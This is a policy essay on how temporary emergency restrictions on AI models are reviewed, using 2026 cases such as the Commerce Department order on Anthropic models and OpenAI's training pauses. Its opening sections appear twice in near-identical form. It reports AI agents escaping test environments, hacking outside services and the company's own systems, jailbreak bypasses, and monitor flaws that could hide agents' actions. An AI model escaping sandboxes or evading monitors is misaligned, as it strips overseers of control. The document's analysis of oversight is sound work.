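# Reviewing temporary emergency restrictions on AI deployment: committees, technical advisers and the missing metric

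## What an emergency restriction is and what a review decides

An emergency restriction is a limit placed quickly on an AI system in response to a serious danger and meant to be temporary. A government may impose it, or a company may impose it on itself. Because the limit is meant to be temporary, someone has to decide later whether it was right, whether it should continue and when it should end. Trade and financial bodies have made such decisions about import limits and market bans for decades, but the practice is new for AI.

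In a simple case, a company sells access to a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Someone finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards, and uses the model to break into a water utility's control software. That evening the government orders the company to switch the model off for all customers. Three weeks later the company writes to the ministry to say that it has trained a filter that blocks the technique, and to ask for the order to be lifted.

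The order is a pause, the bluntest form of emergency restriction, because it stops an activity entirely for a time. The activity here is external deployment, making a model available to customers. The company's own engineers may go on using the model (internal deployment) unless the order covers them too. Many restrictions stop short of a pause. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in mid-2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, who keep their access under such a limit.

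A trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may impose the restriction. For the water utility, it could be a confirmed break-in or a demonstration that a break-in was possible, and the second would cover far more models. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, has a developer pause whenever its model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high threshold for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but they also wanted the evaluations to catch every dangerous model. They left open where to set the threshold.

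A standing committee, a permanent body with fixed membership and procedure that reviews restrictions as they arise, could answer the company's letter. Few of its members could test a filter themselves, so they would rely on technical advisers, people or bodies outside the committee who supply findings of fact and leave the decision to it. A technical assessment is an adviser's findings on what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

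The restriction should also carry an expiry date, on which it ends unless the committee renews it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expect no renewal can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and that the date gives everyone who wants to sway the vote a deadline to work toward. The default rule, which may be the most important clause in the committee's rules, settles what happens if the committee cannot agree. If eight members split four to four on the day the order expires, customers get the model back the next morning under a default that the restriction lapses, but not under a default that it continues.

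### Bans, licences, recalls and injunctions

A permanent ban has no planned end. Finke cites a proposal never to develop certain levels of AI capability, and notes that an agreement built on it would contain no condition for loosening the ban. People can still argue that a ban is unwise, but it isn't meant to end when a danger passes.

When a product needs a licence before release, the examination comes first, as when a drug maker must satisfy a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In an emergency, the authority acts first and examines afterwards. A product recall deals with a defect that somebody has already identified. The carmaker replaces the faulty airbag, and the driver takes the car home. The company with the new filter would like its case to look like a recall. The committee mainly has to find out whether the filter fixes the defect or only covers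 one symptom of a larger problem.

A court injunction is more like an emergency restriction, since it too is temporary. The law firm Ward Hadaway's *Judicial review* defines it as an order to do or not do something until a final decision. A judge might forbid a company to release a model trained on disputed data until the court rules on who owns the data. That order ends with the lawsuit, whether or not any danger has passed.

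People often call general moratoriums pauses too. An open letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a stop of about ten years, enforced by having manufacturers make only chips that run existing models and cannot practically train new ones. Neither plan depends on a particular model failing a test or causing an incident. Alaga and Schuett name this as one of the main differences between their scheme and a moratorium. The chip plan would also be hard to relax quickly, because factories need much longer to change what they produce than a committee needs to vote.

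Real measures mix these types. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models developed by Anthropic. It ended the restriction 18 days later by declaring that exports no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a commercial model. The vocabulary came from licensing and recalls, but the measure worked as an emergency restriction because it took effect at once, on a security concern, and officials lifted it after further examination.

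### Four questions and the evidence for each

The committee would do better to consider four questions separately than to answer the company's letter with a yes or a no. The questions can have different answers, and evidence that settles one may be no help with another.

*Was the restriction justified when the government imposed it?* To answer this, reviewers need a record of what officials knew that evening, what they could have checked in the time they had, and whether the trigger was met. Without that record, the question may be unanswerable. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. If that account is right, a later reviewer would have had little written evidence to judge.

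Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in tests Anthropic ran after the June order, every other model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration at issue, including several less capable models. If officials could have run that comparison in an hour before signing, the result counts against their decision. If the comparison took specialists two weeks, the result matters little in judging the original decision but a good deal in deciding whether to prolong the order.

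Deciding whether the restriction is still needed requires fresh evidence. Advisers can attack the new filter and report how often they get through. They can also check whether rival products already offer attackers the same help, in which case keeping one model off protects very little. Anthropic reported that its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That result is useful, but it covers only one known technique, and a committee would also worry about techniques nobody has reported yet.

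Whether a restriction should continue need not depend on whether it was justified when it was imposed. The reason for a sensible order can disappear within weeks. A minister can also act hastily on thin evidence, and the engineers who then examine the model may find something worse than anyone had alleged. A committee that lifted that order because it was made hastily would release a dangerous model over a procedural fault.

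To decide whether a restriction is wider than necessary, the committee has to compare it with narrower ones that would deal with the same danger, such as blocking only security-related requests or serving only customers whose identity the company has checked. For this it needs to know how the company identifies its customers, what its systems can enforce, and who is losing what while the model is off, which tests of the model won't provide. The June order was formally aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore cut off everyone, which made the order in effect a pause.

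A restriction can also cover related models and research. Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer stop training the model that failed, stop developing and deploying similar ones, restrict access to similar ones already on the market and hold back related research. They do not settle what makes two models similar, so a committee reviewing such a pause would have to decide. Narrowing a restriction can also leave users with some of the burden. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter that helped bring Fable 5 back also flagged more harmless coding requests, so people regained access to a model that was less useful for some ordinary work.

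The committee has to say in advance which finding would be enough to end the restriction. Finke calls a condition that loosens a restriction a relaxation condition, and one that ends it for good a termination condition. He wants such conditions to be accurate, so that they track the real danger, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether they have been met. He observes that meeting one of these aims generally makes the other harder to meet.

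He gives an example of a clear condition that would have failed badly. In work published in 2025, Zou and colleagues paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. Over a combined 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, though many succeeded on some. When the system was then opened to a public challenge, several people found strategies within five days that worked on all ten. A committee that had promised to restore the model if no tester got through all ten cases in 3,000 hours would have restored it, then learned in under a week that this was a mistake.

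Interested parties will also try to exploit whatever condition the committee writes. Finke expects companies to work to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and he expects opponents of relaxation to spend resources on keeping a limit in place after it has become safe to lift. If the condition were a period without incidents, someone could even stage an incident. Older treaties are little help in writing the condition. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that names specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. A trade committee deciding whether to lift import limits could at least look at a country's foreign reserves, but AI risk has no comparable number.

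### Why neither side should decide alone

The ministry that imposed the restriction has an obvious claim to review it, since it knows why it acted, may hold intelligence it cannot share, and can move fast, but it also has incentives to keep the restriction too long. An official who lifts a restriction too early may have to explain a public disaster, while the damage from keeping it a month too long is spread over thousands of customers, most of whom will never trace it back to the official. Lifting it can also look like admitting that the original order was a mistake, so judgments about whether the order was justified at the time can affect the decision about whether it is still needed. The ministry may also find the restriction useful as leverage.

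In the June case, the Commerce Department withdrew its own order in under three weeks, which shows that a body that imposes a restriction can change its mind. But the department that issued the order also housed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards, and signed the letter that ended the restrictions. Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions together with new commitments to the government, including expanded early access to its models for testing. It did not present the commitments as a condition for lifting the restrictions, and they may not have been. Outsiders have no good way to tell, and an independent committee that published its reasons would make that easier.

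The restricted company should be heard at length because it knows more about its model than anyone else, but that knowledge is a poor reason to let it decide. It loses money and customers every week the model is offline. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to skip dangerous-capability evaluations because evaluations take time and developers have an incentive to deploy quickly. On the day of the June order, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and judged the bypass minor. Its later tests supported that view, and it may have been right all along. Still, Anthropic chose the comparison models and decided what separated a minor bypass from a serious one. By its own account, the industry then had no agreed way to rate severity, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

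A company that pauses its own model may be slow to admit that the pause was unnecessary, or quick to end it when a competitor releases something better. I would guess the second is more common, but outsiders can't check either without seeing the company's evidence.

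## What an emergency restriction is and what a review decides

An emergency restriction on artificial intelligence is a limit on an AI system that is adopted quickly in response to a serious danger and meant to be temporary. A government may impose it, or a company may impose it on itself. Because the limit is temporary, someone has to decide later whether it was right, whether it should continue and when it should end. Trade and financial bodies have made such decisions about import limits and market bans for decades, but the practice is new for AI.

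In a simple case, a company sells access to a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Someone finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards, and uses the model to break into a water utility's control software. That evening the government orders the company to switch the model off for all customers. Three weeks later the company writes to the ministry to say it has trained a filter that blocks the technique, and asks to switch the model back on.

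The order is a pause, the bluntest form of emergency restriction, because it stops an activity entirely for a time. Here the activity is external deployment, or making a model available to customers. The company's own engineers may keep using the model (internal deployment) unless the order covers them too. Other restrictions stop short of a pause. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington asked OpenAI in mid-2026 to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Under such a limit, those partners keep their access.

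A trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may impose the restriction. For the water utility, it could be a confirmed break-in or merely a demonstration that a break-in was possible, which would cover far more models. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, uses failed tests as the trigger: a developer pauses whenever its model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities. The proposal calls for a very high threshold for failure, because a pause is so intrusive, but one that still catches every dangerous model. It leaves open where to set that threshold.

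A standing committee, a permanent body with fixed membership and procedure that reviews restrictions as they arise, could answer the company's letter. Few of its members could test a filter themselves, so they would rely on technical advisers, people or bodies outside the committee who supply findings of fact and leave the decision to it. A technical assessment is an adviser's findings on what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

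The restriction should also have an expiry date, on which it ends unless the committee renews it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who expect no renewal can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and that the date gives everyone who wants to sway the vote a deadline to work toward. The committee's default rule, which settles what happens if members cannot agree, may well be the most important clause to a negotiator. Suppose eight members split four to four on the day the restriction expires. Customers get the model back the next morning if the default is to let the restriction lapse, but the model stays off if the default is to continue it.

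### Bans, licences, recalls and injunctions

A permanent ban has no planned end. Finke cites a proposal never to develop certain levels of AI capability, and notes that such an agreement would contain no condition for loosening it. People can still argue that a ban is unwise, but it isn't meant to last only until a danger passes.

In an emergency, the authority acts first and examines afterwards. Licensing reverses that order, so a drug maker must satisfy a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A product recall deals with a defect that somebody has already identified, such as a faulty airbag, and the driver can use the car again once the carmaker has replaced the part. The company with the new filter would like its case to look like a recall. The committee mainly has to find out whether the filter fixes the defect, as a new airbag does, or only treats one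 symptom of a larger problem.

A court injunction is more like an emergency restriction, since it is also temporary. *Judicial review*, a guide by the law firm Ward Hadaway, describes an injunction as an order to act or refrain from acting until a final decision. A judge might forbid a company to release a model trained on disputed data until the court has ruled on who owns the data. That order would end with the lawsuit, whether or not any danger had passed.

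People often call general moratoriums pauses too. An open letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a stop of about ten years. Manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models and cannot practically train new ones. Neither plan is triggered by a particular model failing a test or causing an incident, and Alaga and Schuett name this as one of the main differences between a moratorium and their scheme. The chip plan would also be hard to relax quickly, because even if a committee voted to do so in an afternoon, factories would need much longer to change what they produce.

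Real measures mix these types. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models developed by Anthropic. It ended the restriction 18 days later by declaring that exports no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling" a commercial model. The vocabulary came from licensing and recalls, but the measure worked as an emergency restriction because it took effect at once, on a security concern, and officials lifted it after a closer look.

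### Four questions and the evidence for each

The committee would do better to consider four questions separately than to answer the company's letter with a single yes or no. The questions can have different answers, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

*Was the restriction justified when the government imposed it?* A reviewer has to answer this from the record of what officials knew that evening, what they could have checked in the time they had, and whether what they knew met the trigger. If they kept no record, the question may be unanswerable. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. If that account is right, a later reviewer would have had little written evidence to judge.

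A review should judge an emergency order by what officials could have known when they signed it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested other models after the June order and that all of them, including less capable ones, could reproduce the single attack demonstration at issue. This finding counts against the officials' decision if they could have run the comparison in an hour before signing. If the comparison took specialists two weeks, the finding matters little in judging that decision, but a good deal in deciding whether to extend the order.

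To decide whether the restriction is still needed, a committee needs fresh evidence. Advisers can attack the new filter and report how often they get through. They can also check whether rival products already offer attackers the same help, in which case restricting one model protects very little. Anthropic said its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That result is useful, but it covers only one known technique, and a committee would also worry about techniques nobody has reported yet.

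Whether a restriction should continue need not depend on whether it was justified when imposed. The reason for a sensible order can disappear within weeks. A minister can also act hastily on thin evidence, and the engineers who then examine the model may find something worse than anyone had alleged. If a committee lifted that order solely because it was hasty, it would release a dangerous model.

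*Is it wider than necessary?* To answer this, the committee has to compare the restriction with narrower ones that would deal with the same danger, such as blocking only security-related requests or serving only customers whose identity the company has checked. Tests of the model will not settle this, because the committee needs to know how the company identifies its customers, what its systems can enforce, and who is losing what while the model is off. The June order formally covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the order was in effect a pause.

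The width of a restriction also depends on what it covers beyond the model itself. Alaga and Schuett would have a developer stop training the model that failed, stop developing and deploying similar ones, restrict access to similar ones already on the market and hold back related research. They do not settle what makes two models similar, so a committee reviewing such a pause would have to decide. Narrowing a restriction also has drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it trained in response to the June order also flagged more harmless coding requests, so some of the burden moved from people who had no model to people whose model worked less well.

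The committee has to state in advance which future finding would be enough to end the restriction. Finke calls a condition that loosens a restriction a relaxation condition, and one that ends it permanently a termination condition. These conditions should be accurate, so that they track the real danger, and verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether they have been met. Finke observes that these two aims generally conflict.

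One of Finke's examples shows that a clear condition for lifting a restriction can be badly wrong. In 2025 Zou and colleagues gave testers good incentives to make an AI system produce harmful output. Over a combined 3,000 hours, testers got harmful output in many of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. Within five days of the researchers opening the challenge to the public, several people had found strategies that worked on all ten. If a committee had promised to restore a model when no tester succeeded on all ten cases in 3,000 hours, it would have had to restore this one, and would have learned within a week that this was a mistake.

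Finke expects companies to try to satisfy the wording of whatever condition the committee writes, regardless of its purpose, and warns that others may spend resources on keeping a limit in place after it has become safe to lift. If the condition were a period without incidents, someone could stage an incident to prolong the limit. Older treaties offer little guidance on writing such a condition. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that names specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. A trade committee deciding whether import limits should end could look at a country's foreign reserves, but AI risk has no comparable number.

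### Why neither side should decide alone

The ministry that imposed the restriction has an obvious claim to review it, because it knows why it acted, may hold intelligence it cannot share, and can move fast. But it also has reasons to keep the restriction too long. An official who lifts it too early may have to explain a public disaster, whereas the damage from an extra month is spread over thousands of customers, most of whom will never trace it to the decision. Lifting the restriction can also look like admitting that the original order was a mistake, so judgments about that order affect the decision about whether the restriction is still needed. The ministry may also find the restriction useful as leverage.

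In the June case, the Commerce Department withdrew its own order in under three weeks, which shows that a body that imposes a restriction can also reverse it. But the same department issued the order, housed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards, and signed the letter that ended the restrictions. Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions together with new commitments to the government, including expanded early access to its models for testing. It did not say that it made the commitments in exchange for the withdrawal, and it may not have done so. Outsiders have no good way to tell, though an independent committee that published its reasons would make it easier.

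The restricted company knows more about its model than anyone else, so it should be heard at length. But it shouldn't make the decision, because it loses money and customers every week the model is offline. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to skip dangerous-capability evaluations altogether, because evaluations take time and developers have an incentive to deploy quickly. On the day of the June order, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and judged the bypass minor. Its later tests supported that view, and it may have been right throughout. Still, Anthropic chose the comparison models and decided what separated a minor bypass from a serious one. By Anthropic's own account, the industry had no agreed way to rate severity at the time, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

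A company that pauses its own model may be slow to admit that the pause was unnecessary, or quick to end it when a competitor releases something better. Outsiders can't tell whether either is happening without access to the company's evidence.

### Courts and committees

A company that objects to a government order can often go to court, so the need for a committee is not obvious. In England and Wales the usual route is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judiciary's guide, *Judicial review*, describes this as a challenge to how the body reached its decision. The court does not replace the body's decision with the one it thinks correct, and the body may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

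Suppose the ministry in the water-utility case gave no reasons where the law required them. The judge would correctly quash the order, the remedy Ward Hadaway lists as most common. But the ministry could reissue the order the next morning with two pages of reasons, and the model would stay off, so the company's customers would notice no change even though it had won. If the ministry had instead done everything properly, the judge would correctly uphold the order, even though the new filter may have removed the danger a week before the hearing.

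A committee would decide whether the restriction is still warranted. It could substitute its own judgement for the ministry's, use evidence that did not exist when the ministry acted, and review the restriction again a month later. Courts in some legal systems weigh whether a measure is proportionate, which is close to asking how broad it should be, but writing the conditions for relaxing a restriction on a frontier model is a different kind of work. A court would still be needed to keep the committee within its powers. In June Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". Judges can enforce much of this, but they would need advisers on the technical facts as much as a committee would.

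### What exists for AI

Researchers who looked briefly in late 2026 for a standing international committee that reviews emergency restrictions on AI found none. The nearest bodies are a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 to assess evidence and build shared agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Such a panel might one day advise a review committee, but assessing evidence is different from deciding whether to renew or lift a restriction.

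Diplomacy in November 2026 did not fill the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call that promises shutdown mechanisms, and the French group CeSIA replied that it lacked means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. Shutdown mechanisms are worth having, but they leave open who decides when to switch models back on. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) added that he wanted it within a year and with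 independent oversight.

Finke's treaty plan also begins with an organisation that states would still have to create. Much of the reasoning about how an AI review committee would work therefore has to draw on trade and financial bodies with similar duties, and on untried proposals.

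## Temporary restrictions on AI so far and who lifted them

In the best-documented cases of 2026, only the body that imposed a restriction on an AI system had the power to lift it. One case was a US government order against two Anthropic models. In the others, OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own work. For each case, a reviewer would ask who imposed the restriction, what evidence they had, how long it was meant to last, who reviewed it and what ended it.

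Governments had temporarily blocked chatbots before the American disputes of 2026. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in early 2026 over sexualised images. The American disputes were mostly about whether a model could break into computer systems, which outsiders find much harder to check.

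### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The order arrived by letter on Friday at 5:21 pm. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department had ordered a limit on foreign nationals only, and Anthropic complied with a full shutdown.

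News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the letter's terms, based on a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed the restriction. The order had no expiry date, so the licence requirement would have stayed in force if officials had lost interest.

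The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers ask for that every day, which is partly why the two sides disagreed so sharply about the demonstration.

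They also disagreed about what had happened beforehand. The administration said that Amazon had raised the concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic pointed out that the US government had itself helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

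These accounts are compatible, because a company can be right that a bypass is minor and still dismiss the people who report it. But a reviewer would want to know whether the government's testers had missed the Amazon technique in the weeks before launch or had seen something like it and thought it tolerable. If they had missed it, the department had learned something new by 12 June. Otherwise, somebody in government had changed the standard between the test and the order.

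Six days after the order, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria the department would use to withdraw the licence requirement, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". These are close to the questions a standing committee would ask. The members could request answers and a briefing, but an answer would not have given them any power to lift the order.

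They asked for a reply by 26 June. That day Lutnick signed a letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios, which saw the letter, reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

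The model with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, because a short list of known organisations is easier to police than the general public. The original order had led to a full shutdown because it required checking users' nationality in real time. Lutnick removed that requirement by extending the permission to the approved organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. The department took two weeks to arrive at this narrower restriction, though it might have been possible on 12 June, at least for Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners was using.

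The remaining controls ended four days later, on 30 June. It is harder to say why they were lifted than who lifted them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense, daily talks between the company and the government from when the block took effect. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure of Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic points to its new filter, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding can't explain why the department waited for new safeguards if the old ones were already that strong.

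Perhaps officials learned from the tests that their first worry had been exaggerated, which would be a good reason to lift the order. Anthropic's new commitments may also have influenced them, but the company had reasons to settle that were unrelated to software vulnerabilities. Bove notes that it had recently filed papers for a share listing, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and that the plan faced the risk of the government turning off its models at will. Its concessions are therefore weak evidence that the danger was real.

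OpenAI faced a milder version of the same restrictions. Semafor reports that it released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, on the same day that Mythos 5 became partly available again. Axios reports that OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable, and describes the whole arrangement as ad hoc.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects OpenAI's training pause to that incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

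On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, had also compromised its own research systems. The same day, it shut down the service that ran isolated training environments and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, and its staff then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this account.

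The same 18 August announcement disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It often uses real software tools, so the training carries some of the risks of using the model. OpenAI gave no start or end date but described the pause in the past tense, so it seems to have ended before outsiders could comment on whether it should.

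On 7 August OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's own safety policy. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The restrictions on Astra therefore followed a test result, while those prompted by the Hugging Face attack followed an actual break-in, much like the two possible triggers in the water-utility case. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release, but did not claim that the administration had made or approved the decision.

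The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. In August OpenAI said it was using smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend and accepts their oversight. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links the restart to new safety and security requirements, which the company had drawn up while the run was on hold. The requirements may have been strict, but outsiders have little to check when the restricted party writes the condition for lifting a restriction during the restriction and then applies it to itself.

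OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, under the Astra restrictions, the computing power the company gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August in the workloads it analysed. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using roughly three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers whose Astra experiments had stopped seem to have run other work instead.

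The restriction may still have worked, because its purpose was to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure environments, and letting a less capable model use the spare chips doesn't affect that. It would matter a great deal if the purpose had been to slow the company down so that safety work could catch up. A committee reviewing a pause would therefore need to know its purpose before judging whether it was working. The figures for the earlier weeks are also easy to misread. Most of the computing power used for Astra-class training between 20 July and 6 August went into testing the new security measures, and a reviewer who saw only that Astra was still running could have mistaken those tests for a breach of the pause.

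### The September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was wider than the previous one, covering both reinforcement learning and inference (running a trained model) for frontier models within the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began.

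OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences with teams of AI agents. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The company fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed. These findings are better evidence that a pause was justified than anything made public in the Fable 5 case.

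It is weaker evidence that the pause ended at the right moment. In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a harder way, or one that the monitors would notice too late. The agents' failure to find something worse in less than two weeks also offers limited reassurance, because the public quickly beat the paid testers in Finke's example.

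OpenAI appears to have decided on its own to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the reasons for the restart but names no person or committee that approved it. OpenAI wrote in its September account of its research that people, not its AI systems, decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, but it did not say which people. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

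Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and could question some technical staff, but OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive material from the summary they published, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own.

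OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Their review covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and earlier, so it can't show whether the system was good enough on 1 October. The groups supplied findings, as technical advisers would, but nothing in the terms reported by The Straits Times gave them a say in when training resumed.

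A pause in training and a hold on release can also run separately. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. Permission to resume training would not by itself have settled whether to release the model.

### Anthropic's delay

At the end of November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The start moved from November to January 2027, and Amodei said he might delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the reasons included the ability of advanced models to find flaws in software and the prospect of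 AI systems designing their successors faster than people could supervise. It adds that no specific breach prompted the decision. Anthropic had already found and repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

The delay fits the idea of an emergency restriction only loosely, because Anthropic planned it without being forced to by an incident, and the work it postponed had not begun. It does have a minimum length, which neither the Commerce Department's order nor OpenAI's pauses had when they were announced. The minimum sets the earliest date the delay could end but no expiry date, and the condition for ending it is that Amodei is satisfied.

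The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in a listing that raised $81 billion according to KTVU. The timing alone doesn't settle why the company slowed down when it did. It may have waited until it had the money, or it may have acted even though directors of a newly listed company might be expected to avoid anything that looks like falling behind. Mint notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so losing six weeks matters.

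### The companies' case for deciding themselves

The companies' best argument for deciding on pauses themselves is speed. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the July incident, the safety, security and research teams are alerted at once to any sign that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An outside committee could not meet in that time, so it would be foolish to make the engineers wait for one.

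The company also has the advantage of knowing the system. OpenAI's staff reviewed workloads individually because a single rule would have been wrong for many of them. They moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, while much other work stayed paused. An outside body that knew only that "training" had stopped would have struggled to make that choice, and might well have delayed the research meant to make resuming safe.

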